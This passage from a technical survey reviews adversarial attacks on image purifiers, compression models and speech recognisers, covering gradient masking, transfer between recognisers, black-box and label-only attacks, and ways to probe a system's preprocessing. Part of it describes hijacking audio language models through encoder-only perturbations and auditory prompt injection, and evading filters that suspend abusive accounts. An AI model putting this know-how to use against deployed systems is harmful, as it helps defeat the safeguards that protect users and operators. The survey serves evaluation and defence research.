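xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2)·∇U(xₖ) + η·zₖ

where η sets the step size and zₖ is random noise. The attacker needs the derivative of each step, which is the derivative of a gradient:

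J = I − (η²/2)·∇²U(xₖ)

Here I is the identity matrix and ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives of U. The original version of this purifier used an activation function made of two straight lines, whose second derivative is zero except at the corner where they meet. This makes ∇²U zero almost everywhere, so J equals I and the exact gradient matches the one from BPDA with the identity. The image crosses many corners during the 1,500 steps, but the gradient does not account for any of these crossings, much as it does not account for the jumps of a quantiser.

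Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with a smooth activation function. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack that used the exact gradient. The 6.08% applies only to the smooth version; the original kept 53.5% accuracy in their tests. The original may be no safer, because an attacker could use the smooth version as a stand-in when attacking it, but that would need a separate test.

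A software setting can also remove the same term. By default, the PyTorch library treats a gradient computed inside a purifier as a constant, which removes the second derivatives. The purifier still works, but the attacker unknowingly gets a gradient that omits how the cleaning changes with the input. Wesego and Rooshenas found this problem in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier built on an image-and-text model. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10, but restoring the missing term reduced both to 0.0%.

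MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. An attacker who doesn't compute second derivatives gets no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient path and measured 25.78% accuracy under a majority vote, or 2.73% if one error in 128 purifications counted as a successful attack. MimicDiffusion did worse than the simpler DiffPure.

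Wesego and Rooshenas wrote about CLIPure while presenting a new purifier, TARO. It denoises the image at two or three noise levels and combines the results. High noise gives a coarse version with less of the attacker's change, and low noise gives a fine version with more detail. With two levels, the purifier moves the image towards

u = u_c + γ·(u_f − u_c)

where u_c is the coarse version, u_f is the fine one, and γ controls how much detail to restore. The best result in their main test was 88.57%, but that attack approximated the gradient in a single step. When they ran a stronger attack through the full process, on 128 images, the two-level version fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. A hybrid that also uses a model of typical adversarial changes kept 87.50%.

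These are high figures for a purifier under a full-gradient attack, and the designers took the main known problem seriously. But the margin of error on 128 images is roughly six to eight points, and the designers ran the attacks themselves. MimicDiffusion and CLIPure had equally impressive results until other researchers tested them and found lower robustness.

Purifiers also tend to share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a single, relatively short diffusion purifier with PGD and EOT, then tried the resulting images on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. With a budget of only 4 brightness levels, the images fooled the other systems 80.4% of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so this shows that changing the purifier alone offers little protection.

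### Compression and realism

Compression models also clean images, since they discard detail that people are unlikely to miss. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue that some of these models resist attacks for reasons other than gradient masking. They focus on realism, which they define as how closely the reconstructed images match natural images as a group. A realistic model replaces lost detail with plausible detail. For example, it may invent the texture of leaves where another model would leave a blur.

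Räber and colleagues tested compression models in front of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, which let the researchers vary realism within a single model. The table gives accuracy under the most effective attack they tried on each system, with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

| Compression model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
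| JPEG | 70.30% | 0.24% |
| ELIC, a learned model without realism training | 60.03% | 4.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 12.20% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 21.10% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 21.18% |

Realistic images are easier to classify, as the figures for unaltered images show, but this explains only part of the benefit. Under attack, MRIC kept a third of its original accuracy in the high-realism setting and 23% in the low-realism setting. For CRDR, the shares were 34% and 19%.

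Räber and colleagues tested for gradient masking in several ways. They compared the exact gradient with two substitutes, the identity and a network trained to imitate the compression model. Against high-realism CRDR, the exact gradient produced the strongest attack of the three, leaving 23.92% accuracy, compared with 26.64% for the imitation and 50.77% for the identity. A gradient from a different realism setting lowered accuracy slightly further, to 21.18%. An older model, Hyperprior, did show masking. It kept 78.72% accuracy under the exact gradient but only 0.02% when the attack used the imitation. Replacing its exact gradient with random numbers made almost no difference, which confirms that the gradient was useless to the attack.

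Räber and colleagues also raised the budget to 16 levels and ran 400 PGD steps. Accuracy fell to about 1% or less in both CRDR settings, as it should if the attack is following a useful gradient. Finally, they measured how rough the loss is around attacked images. It was about six times as rough with CRDR as with the classifier alone, but almost equally rough in the two realism settings. This supports the claim that realism adds no masking, though they acknowledge that CRDR itself has some.

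The main weakness of the study is that most of the attacks used only ten PGD steps. Räber and colleagues tried longer attacks on CRDR with 5,000 images. At a budget of 8 levels, going from 10 to 400 steps cut accuracy from 24.36% to 6.46% in the high-realism setting and from 8.56% to 1.52% in the low-realism setting. Realism still helped, and the ratio between the two accuracies grew, but most of the apparent robustness disappeared. Accuracy was still falling slightly between 200 and 400 steps. The MRIC figures in the table come from ten-step attacks without stand-ins, so they are probably too high as well.

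The ImageNet results are not comparable with DiffPure's CIFAR-10 figures, but Du and colleagues also ran a small ImageNet test. With a budget of 4 levels and a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure kept 22% accuracy on 100 images. High-realism CRDR kept 19.22% at that budget after 400 steps. Their accuracy under attack was therefore roughly equal, although DiffPure was more accurate on unaltered images, at 77% against 62%. CRDR takes far less computation to run and test. Räber and colleagues report that it processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes more than an hour. They left out diffusion-based compression models, which produce the most realistic images, because testing them would have required too much computation.

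Realistic compression also did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and accuracy fell for all of them.

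## Speech recognition and the failure of attacks to transfer

Designers add purifiers to stop attacks, but they built speech recognisers as pipelines because hand-built features and a search for likely words made them more accurate. Those stages also seemed to hinder attackers. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report that Houdini, the best targeted attack before theirs, could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Houdini's designers judged speech much harder to attack than images.

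In 2018, white-box attackers made adversarial examples that got past both stages, but these almost never worked on another recogniser, even one with the same design and training data. An attacker therefore seemed to need the system's code and weights to break it. How much protection this offers depends on why the examples fail to transfer.

### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes how a classic recogniser turns this list into text. The table gives the main stages and the derivative of each.

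| Stage | What it does | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Cuts the sound into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and fades their edges | The fixed fading weights |
| Fourier transform | Measures the strength and phase of each frequency in a frame | Fixed coefficients |
| Squared magnitude | Keeps the strength and discards the phase | Twice the input value |
| Mel filter | Weights the frequencies roughly as the human ear does | Depends on the filter, but exists |
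| Logarithm | Compresses loudness, again like the ear | One divided by the input value |
| Cosine transform | Summarises the result in a few numbers | Fixed coefficients |
| Recurrent network | Gives each frame a probability for every letter | Exists once the attacker unrolls the network |
| Decoder | Searches for the likeliest text | None that an attacker can use |

The stages from the Fourier transform to the cosine transform produce the Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short list of numbers for each frame. Each stage is a fixed formula with a derivative, so the chain rule applies to them as if they were extra layers of a neural network.

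Differentiable stages can still make the gradient unreliable over larger steps. Suppose a feature is the logarithm of a frequency's squared strength, and the strength is 0.01. The derivative is 2/0.01 = 200, so a linear estimate is that raising the strength by 0.05 adds 10 to the feature. The actual increase is 3.6. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM, which takes a single full-budget step, could not produce a chosen phrase on DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser with an LSTM network. They attributed this to the MFCC calculation and the many rounds of the LSTM. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors, and an iterative attack could produce chosen phrases.

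The decoder is a more serious obstacle. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network assigns probabilities to the letters, the space and a "blank" in every frame. To turn a string with one symbol per frame into text, the decoder merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "aab--b" becomes "abb". Many strings give the same text, because people speak at different speeds, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that produce it.

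A decoder cannot check every possible text because there are too many. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, while a beam search keeps several candidate texts and extends the best of them. Both produce discrete output, so a small change to the sound usually leaves the text unchanged.

Engineers had already solved this problem for training by using the CTC loss, a smooth function equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct text. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank, written "-". A greedy decoder picks the blank twice and outputs nothing. Three strings produce the text "a": "aa", "a-" and "-a". Their total probability is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64, which gives a loss of 0.45. If an attacker raises the probability of "a" to 0.45 in both frames, the decoder still outputs nothing, but the loss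 falls to 0.36. The attacker can keep lowering the loss until the probability of "a" passes 0.5 and the decoder outputs "a".

### White-box attacks that worked

Carlini and Wagner differentiated through everything except the decoder. They minimised the size of the change to the audio plus a multiple of the CTC loss for their chosen phrase, and counted a success only if the real decoder produced exactly that phrase. Each time they succeeded, they lowered the permitted loudness of the change and continued.

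The attack succeeded every time on 100 recordings with ten random target phrases each. The average change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card. The attack could also make the recognizer transcribe music as speech, and transcribe speech as silence with changes more than 45 decibels quieter than the original.

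The choice of decoder still had some effect. A refined loss function made the changes quieter, 38 decibels below the recording, but guaranteed the target phrase only with a greedy decoder. Beam search often produced a transcription that was closer to the target phrase than to the original but did not match it exactly.

Kaldi, another popular recogniser, has a different back end. Its neural network estimates which small unit of sound the speaker is producing, and a graph search combines these estimates with a dictionary and a grammar. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, rebuilt the feature extraction as four extra network layers and avoided differentiating the search. Many sequences of sound units produce the same sentence, so they used forced alignment, a standard tool, to pick the sequence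 that best fitted the existing recording. They then altered the recording to move the network's output towards that sequence. To hide the change, they used the model of human hearing from MP3 compression, which predicts which sounds will mask others.

The attack produced the exact target sentence in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of audio and how strictly it followed the hearing model. Altering a ten-second recording took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a test, 22 listeners transcribed the altered recordings as accurately as the originals, and none recognised the hidden sentences.

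The alignment considerably affected how well the attack worked. Schönherr and colleagues measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended text. Under one setting of the hearing model, the error rate against the target sentence was 64% when they spread the sound units evenly over the recording and 36% when they used forced alignment. An evaluator who had tried only the even spread could have mistaken the effect of a poor choice of target for protection from the graph search.

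These examples were fragile. Schönherr and colleagues found that MP3 compression distorted the hidden sentence, although it did not restore the original one. Their attack was oblivious, since they had not designed it to survive compression. Carlini and Wagner accounted for MP3 by treating it as the identity on the backward pass, and their examples survived with a change about 15 decibels louder. Schönherr and colleagues did not try their attack through a loudspeaker and microphone, and Yakura and Sakuma (2018) note in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* that Carlini and Wagner's examples never succeeded over the air. According to the 2020 survey, Yakura and Sakuma's own attack worked over the air at a distance of half a metre and needed 18 hours.

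### Examples that work on only one recogniser

Few attackers have the weights of a commercial voice assistant. Attackers who lack an image classifier's weights can often build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and rely on it to fool the target too. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested whether this works for speech, under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker.

Researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed that fixes the starting weights. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one copy transcribe them as phrases such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 resulting examples produced the target phrase on another copy, even among its ten most likely transcriptions. Examples also failed to transfer between copies trained with the same seed, because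 graphics cards introduce small random variations during training and the finished networks still differ. A second experiment used PGD, which can make examples that the attacked model transcribes as the target phrase with high confidence. None of about 240,000 examples transferred.

Attacks with easier targets did sometimes transfer. When the attackers aimed for the surrogate's second choice of transcription, the other copies produced that text in 6.5% of cases for low-confidence examples and 40% for high-confidence ones. For the third choice, the figures were 3% and 31%. So the copies share some weaknesses, and transfer gets harder as the target moves further from the original text.

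The survey also mentions an exception. An earlier attack, CommanderSong, built examples on Kaldi that also worked on a commercial recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues guessed that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same pre-trained Kaldi model. They warned that examples might transfer between a public model and models fine-tuned from it, and later work supported this.

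### Removing one stage at a time

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), tried to find out which stage of the pipeline prevents transfer by removing or changing parts of it. They started with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they did, so they could not tell how any part affected transfer. They then switched to a recogniser small enough for some examples to transfer.

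The small recogniser had about 250,000 weights and used a plain recurrent network instead of an LSTM. It identified the spoken numbers one to nine from one-second clips. The researchers trained five copies with identical settings, including the random seed, and the copies averaged 95% accuracy. They then attacked each copy for up to 500 iterations, trying every wrong number as the target. They kept only the examples that the attacked copy classified as the target with more than 99% confidence, which left 4,050 adversarial samples. A sample transferred if another copy also output the attacker's number. For each variation, they changed one thing and retrained all five copies.

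| Version of the recogniser | Transfer to other copies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 42% | 95% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCC | 60% | 95% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% | 94% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a letter per frame | 99% | not given |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% | 92% |
| Sequences of four numbers | 4% | 95% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% | 93% |

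Adversarial images sent through the speech pipeline as one long row of pixels transferred less often than adversarial audio did. When the researchers trained a conventional image network of similar size on MNIST digits, all its adversarial examples transferred. The two tests used different digits and different attacks, but they suggest that the speech pipeline, rather than sound itself, hinders transfer.

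Overfitting probably explains the MFCC result. Without MFCC, transfer fell from 65% after 50 iterations to 57% after 500, which suggests that the longer attack increasingly exploited quirks of one copy. With MFCC, the rate stayed constant, and the researchers infer that the fixed features smooth the network's decisions. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) also lists overfitting to the surrogate as a reason audio attacks fail to transfer.

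### How much of this is due to recurrence

Replacing the recurrent network raised the transfer rate from 42% to 88%, so recurrence evidently hinders transfer in a small recogniser. But the experiment measured transfer, not white-box robustness. All 4,050 samples had already fooled the copy they were generated on, which included the recurrent network, so recurrence did not stop an attacker who had the gradient.

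Recurrence alone also doesn't prevent transfer. The version with a single label per clip kept both the recurrent network and MFCC, and 99% of its samples transferred. Recurrence seems to matter when the attacker has to control a whole sequence of outputs, one for each frame. The convolutional replacement changed the memory and also made the network treat each frame separately, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the increase in transfer came from the second change.

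Full-size recognisers don't need recurrence to resist transferred attacks either. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained several large recognisers on 1,000 hours of speech using wav2letter, which has no recurrent network. No adversarial example transferred between them. They attribute this to the size of the networks and the number of possible outputs, which they think hide the effect of any single stage.

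Longer targets may fail to transfer simply because the attacker needs every word to be right. If each number in a four-number sequence transferred independently with the control's probability of 42%, all four would transfer with a probability of 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, which is close to the measured rate of 4%. The same calculation gives 7% for a three-word phrase such as "open the door", but none of the survey's 2,253 examples with that target transferred. The chance for each word must therefore be much lower in a full-size recogniser.

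Speaker identification systems fit this account. They have nearly the same pipeline as speech recognisers but output one label, the speaker's name, and targeted attacks on them do transfer. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues therefore suggested protecting speaker identification by adding a speech recogniser that checks the words first. They expected real recognisers to remain robust to transferred attacks, because the features that prevent transfer, such as a large vocabulary and long outputs, also make a recogniser useful.

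There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The attack penalised large changes but set no limit on them, so the figures do not describe a fixed perturbation budget. And a sample counted as a success only if it produced exactly the output the attacker wanted, so a transferred example that turned a sentence into nonsense would have counted as a failure.

### Attacks on the feature stage

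A hand-built feature stage makes gradient-based examples transfer less, but it also gives attackers a target that many recognisers share. The squared-magnitude step discards phase, so different sounds can produce identical features. For example, reversing the order of the samples in a single frame leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged. Filters also remove sounds that a person would hear. The network receives the same features for such inputs, so it cannot tell them apart, whatever its weights are.

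Signal-processing attacks exploit this mismatch between the feature stage and human hearing. They need no gradient, and they transfer because they do not depend on the network. The 2020 survey lists one that hides commands in what sounds like noise. It worked on 12 speech and speaker recognition systems, with around ten queries and a few seconds of computation. Another leaves speech clear to a listener but garbles the transcript. It worked on six systems with about 15 queries, and still worked over a telephone line.

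As of 2022, these attacks had limits that gradient-based ones did not. Nobody had demonstrated one that both sounded normal and produced a chosen sentence. The survey argues that adversarial training is unlikely to help against them, because a malicious sound and an ordinary one can give almost the same features, and a network that learns to treat them differently may lose accuracy on ordinary speech.

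A defender can use the same stage to detect an attack. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) propose converting the features back into sound and listening to the result. If the pipeline has filtered out the covering noise, the hidden command should become audible. They did not test this defence, which would need a person or another recogniser to check the reconstructed sound.

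### Recognisers with similar pre-training

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) contradicted the expectation that targeted examples would not transfer. It studied newer recognisers such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts. In this self-supervised stage, the network typically learns to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Engineers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech. These models take the raw waveform as input instead of MFCCs and use a transformer instead of a recurrent network, but they still output a sequence of characters and use the CTC loss.

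Olivier and colleagues took 85 recordings and assigned each an unrelated sentence as its target. They attacked one Wav2Vec2 and one HuBERT model together for 10,000 steps, and used a third model to decide which version of each example to keep. The noise was 30 decibels below the speech. They then tested the examples on 12 other public recognisers. In the table, the third column is one minus the word error rate against the target sentence, and the fourth is the word error rate against the correct one, capped at 100%.

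| Recognisers tested | Number | Success at producing the target | Error on the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, with pre-training data like the surrogates' | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, with other or additional data | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The last row also shows that an exact-match test can miss serious transcription errors. The attack almost never made these four recognisers produce the attacker's words, so it failed by the standard of the earlier studies. Yet one of them, a recurrent model that normally gets 3% of words wrong, had an error rate of 86%, too high to count as robust for a user who needs a correct transcript.

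To isolate the cause, Olivier and colleagues compared Wav2Vec2 networks with and without the self-supervised stage. Adversarial examples made on pre-trained networks with full fine-tuning partly succeeded on other pre-trained networks. Between a pre-trained network and one without pre-training, the character-level success rate never exceeded about 11%, no better than the overlap between two random sentences. The comparison included pre-trained networks with error rates as high as those without pre-training, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference. The networks without pre-training also had no MFCC stage and no recurrence, so removing those two stages is not enough to make full-size recognisers vulnerable to transfer.

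Transfer also depended on the attack method. Olivier and colleagues used dropout, a common training technique, to randomly switch off parts of the surrogate during the attack. This slowed the attack on the surrogate but stopped the examples from overfitting to it. Without dropout, their examples did not transfer. Earlier studies had not used it, so some of the zero transfer rates they reported may reflect a weaker attack. Even with dropout, targeted examples did not transfer to the recognisers trained without self-supervision.

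Their explanation starts with the precision of the target. There are about 10²⁶ possible five-word English sentences, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten labels. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with attacks that dictated the classifier's first choice, then its first two choices in order, and so on. As the attacks dictated more choices, transfer fell from over 30% towards 10%, the level of chance, while success on the attacked network stayed above 95%. They also made speech attacks easier by asking only for the word "But" at the start of an otherwise correct transcript. These attacks transferred between five small recognisers trained without self-supervision in 18% of cases.

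Olivier and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a precise target must manipulate many of the patterns a network has learned, and that the example transfers only if the other network has learned most of the same ones. Transcription can succeed with many different sets of patterns, so two recognisers trained from scratch may share few of them. Self-supervised networks learn to predict hidden sound, which requires a fuller description of speech, so they should end up more alike. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap, so the claim remains a hypothesis. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, a later version of the paper, calls self-supervised learning "a major cause" of transfer, whereas the first version called it the main cause.

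The hypothesis fits both earlier studies, since long sequences and large vocabularies make the target more precise, while accepting near-miss transcriptions makes it less precise. It also implies that transfer depends on both the surrogate and the recogniser, not on the recogniser alone. A recogniser can therefore resist attacks built on every surrogate available today and become vulnerable when someone publishes a network similar to it.

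### Whisper and audio language models

Many organisations now fine-tune a public recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can then use the public model as an excellent surrogate for the private one. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) built untargeted examples on four public models, two of them versions of Whisper, and tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, without ever querying the private models. Changes at least 27 decibels below the speech raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Models remained vulnerable after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

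Their defence fine-tunes the private model on adversarial examples made from the public one and penalises changes in the private model's internal representation of the sound. With a further component, described below, it reduced the error rate under the original attack to 27.8%. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error rate much less, which they attribute to its having to resist every possible change instead of only those that work on the public model.

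An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to the public model, using other recordings, and attack the result. Nafez and colleagues found that their first two components gave limited protection against this adaptive attack. They added examples that combine the gradients of the public and private models. This helped considerably against the adaptive attack but weakened the defence against the original one. The figure of 27.8% therefore applies to an attacker who uses the public model as it is.

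Transfer between different families of recogniser is still patchy. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, without the self-supervised stage used for HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Most of the attacks that *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) built on a small version of Whisper had little effect on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. One new attack did transfer to them and to other sizes of Whisper. It alters the features that a self-supervised model extracts and uses a neural network to turn them back into speech, rather than adjusting the waveform directly. The overlap hypothesis would predict this result, since the attack changes patterns that many recognisers are likely to use.

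*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies live speech, where an attacker has to produce the noise before hearing the words it will cover. The attack uses a language model to guess what the speaker will say next. It raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec2 model from 2% to 36%, with noise 20 decibels below the speech. With no delay between listening and attacking, it also beat PGD, even though PGD had the complete recording and the correct transcript. The paper's PGD results are therefore probably well short of the worst case.

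A single attack with a simple goal can work on many recordings. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, describe how one snippet of sound can make Whisper stop transcribing early by causing it to produce the marker that ends its output. The attacker only has to induce that one symbol rather than a whole sentence. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tests reusable disturbances meant to protect speakers from unwanted transcription on four commercial recognisers, and reports better transfer than three competing methods.

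Audio language models, which answer questions about sound or hold spoken conversations, add a large language model to the end of the pipeline, but an attacker does not need that model's gradient. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the encoder of a public Whisper model to convert sound into an internal representation. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack that synthesises a spoken command, records the encoder's output for it, and then searches for a single perturbation that moves the encoder's output for any recording towards that of the command. The language model then receives a representation close to the command's.

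Some of these models instead convert sound into discrete tokens, a step with no usable derivative, like the quantisers discussed earlier. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) attacked models with continuous, discrete and mixed inputs, using disturbances that resemble a room's natural echo. Its attacks ran for 3,000 optimisation steps on the discrete models and 2,000 on the others.

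## Attacks that need no gradient from the target

An attacker who can submit inputs and observe the outputs doesn't need a gradient of the whole system, so the failure of gradient-based attacks doesn't show that a pipeline is robust. Attacks exist for systems that return a score for every class, systems that return only the final label, and systems that accept no queries from outsiders. These attacks differ in how many queries they need and how well they handle stages with discontinuous outputs.

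### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the system returns scores, the attacker can measure the gradient without backpropagation. The method of finite differences changes one input at a time by a small amount h and records how the loss responds:

∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x)] / h

Here eⱼ is a vector with 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. With 10,000 inputs, one gradient takes about 10,000 queries, and 100 steps of PGD take about a million. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-sided version that needs two queries per input. For an ImageNet classifier whose images have 268,203 values, a single gradient then takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds per query.

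ZOO avoids this work by never computing the whole gradient. It estimates the derivatives for a small batch of pixels, changes those pixels immediately, and moves on to another batch, starting with the pixels that seem most important. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found it about as effective as the best white-box attack of the time.

Another approach is to change every input at once in a random direction u, and to average over k such directions:

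∇L ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x)] / h · uᵢ

This takes k + 1 queries however many inputs there are, but a small k gives a noisy answer. In the linear score with 10,000 inputs, 100 random directions give the right sign for only 54% of the weights. Shifting every input by 0.03 according to those signs adds about 0.24 to the score, compared with 3 for the true signs. Reaching the 1.5 that flips the decision takes about 4,550 directions. Measuring half the weights one by one would also reach 1.5, with 5,000 queries, so random directions alone still require many queries when there are many inputs. They save more queries when the attacker can guess what kind of change matters and tries only that kind, such as coarse patterns.

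Both methods work poorly when a stage's output jumps. Suppose the quantiser with levels 0.25 apart precedes the linear score. A probe of 0.001 pushes an input across a boundary only 0.4% of the time, so about 9,960 of the 10,000 measurements are zero. The other 40 show a jump of 0.25, so the estimated slope is 250 times too steep. Equally small steps in random directions have the same problem, because most inputs are too far from a boundary to cross one.

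Larger probes solve the problem here. An attacker who moves each input by the full budget of 0.03, first up and then down, uses 20,000 queries and finds about 1,200 moves that raise the score. Making all these moves at once adds the full 3 to the score. Large probes are less reliable on a real network, because the effect of changing one input depends on the others.

### Random search

Random search tries random changes and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that AutoAttack uses.

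1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the shift inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Submit the image. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

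In a run of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves eight times. If each square starts by covering 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, its sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

Each trial compares two images that may differ by 2ε in every pixel of the square, so it doesn't matter if the slope at any one point is zero or misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues contrast this with finite-difference attacks, which gradient masking can also defeat. On ImageNet, their untargeted attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. It also had a higher success rate than white-box gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, which is evidence against the premise that attackers need the gradient.

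A failed run is still only weak evidence of robustness. The convergence proof covers a variant of the attack on smooth functions, not step functions. Randomness in the target also interferes with step 3, since a lucky draw can make a useless square look helpful. This may be why Boytsov and colleagues' randomly chosen set of three systems withstood Square Attack.

### Attacks that see only the label

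An attacker who sees only labels usually can't tell whether a small change to an image helped, because the label stays the same. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting from a heavily changed image that the system already gets wrong. The attack moves this image towards the original in small steps and rejects any step that restores the correct label. The result always fools the system, so evaluators report how close it is to the original instead of a success rate.

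Later attacks save queries by estimating which way the boundary between labels faces. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, give the usual estimate, which two attacks called HopSkipJump and QEBA share:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + α·u_b) · u_b

The attacker takes an image near the decision boundary and submits B copies, each shifted by a distance α in a random direction. Each direction is weighted by φ, which is +1 if the resulting label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The weighted average points into the region where the attack succeeds. QEBA also searches in fewer dimensions than the image has. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, its results levelled off after about 10,000 queries per image.

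The number of queries understates how hard it is to attack a system that watches for abuse. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that a filter for malware or harmful content may throttle or suspend an account after it flags a query as bad. An attack that probes the decision boundary from both sides makes many such queries. Their redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer bad queries, but often needed many more harmless ones. They describe designing an attack that needs few bad queries as an open problem.

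### Preprocessing the attacker does not know

Researchers had mostly tested label-only attacks on networks without preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues put common preprocessing stages in front of an ImageNet classifier and measured the average ℓ2 length of the smallest adversarial change that each attack found. The table shows their results for untargeted HopSkipJump, where a larger number means a weaker attack.

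| Preprocessing | Attack ignores the stage | Attack models the stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A learned compression model | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The attacks lose strength because they make changes that the stage removes. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest. If an attack changes the ignored pixels as much as the others, the Euclidean length of its total change is 1,024/224 = 4.6 times what is necessary. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives about 16.5, which matches the measured figure.

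By the same arithmetic, the largest losses are smaller than they look. Bilinear resizing made the attack's perturbation seven times as long in total, but the larger image has 21 times as many pixels, so the average change per pixel grew by only about 55%. Bit reduction and JPEG each weakened the attack more than 2.5-fold, and those losses do not depend on a change in image size.

An attacker who knows the stage can avoid the waste. For cropping and resizing, the attacker submits images that are already the right size, so the stage leaves them alone, and runs an ordinary attack on those. The last step is to find the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the same small image. Resizing is a linear operation, M, so this has an exact solution:

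x_adv = x + M⁺(m_adv − Mx)

where m_adv is the small adversarial image and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which picks the shortest change that works. For bit reduction and JPEG, the attacker applies the stage to each probe before submitting it. The probes then concentrate on directions that survive the stage, and a smooth copy of the stage carries the estimate back to the original image.

When the attacker had this knowledge, the classifier was easier to attack with bit reduction or JPEG than with no preprocessing. The quantiser had the same effect under an ℓ2 budget.

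The attacker can also find out which stage the system uses. The procedure is a series of guesses:

1. Find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change is likely to flip one of the two labels.
2. Guess a stage, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels. Alter both images in ways that this stage would remove completely.
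3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, the labels can't change. If it is wrong, at least one label probably will. Repeat until the chance of a false confirmation is below 1%.

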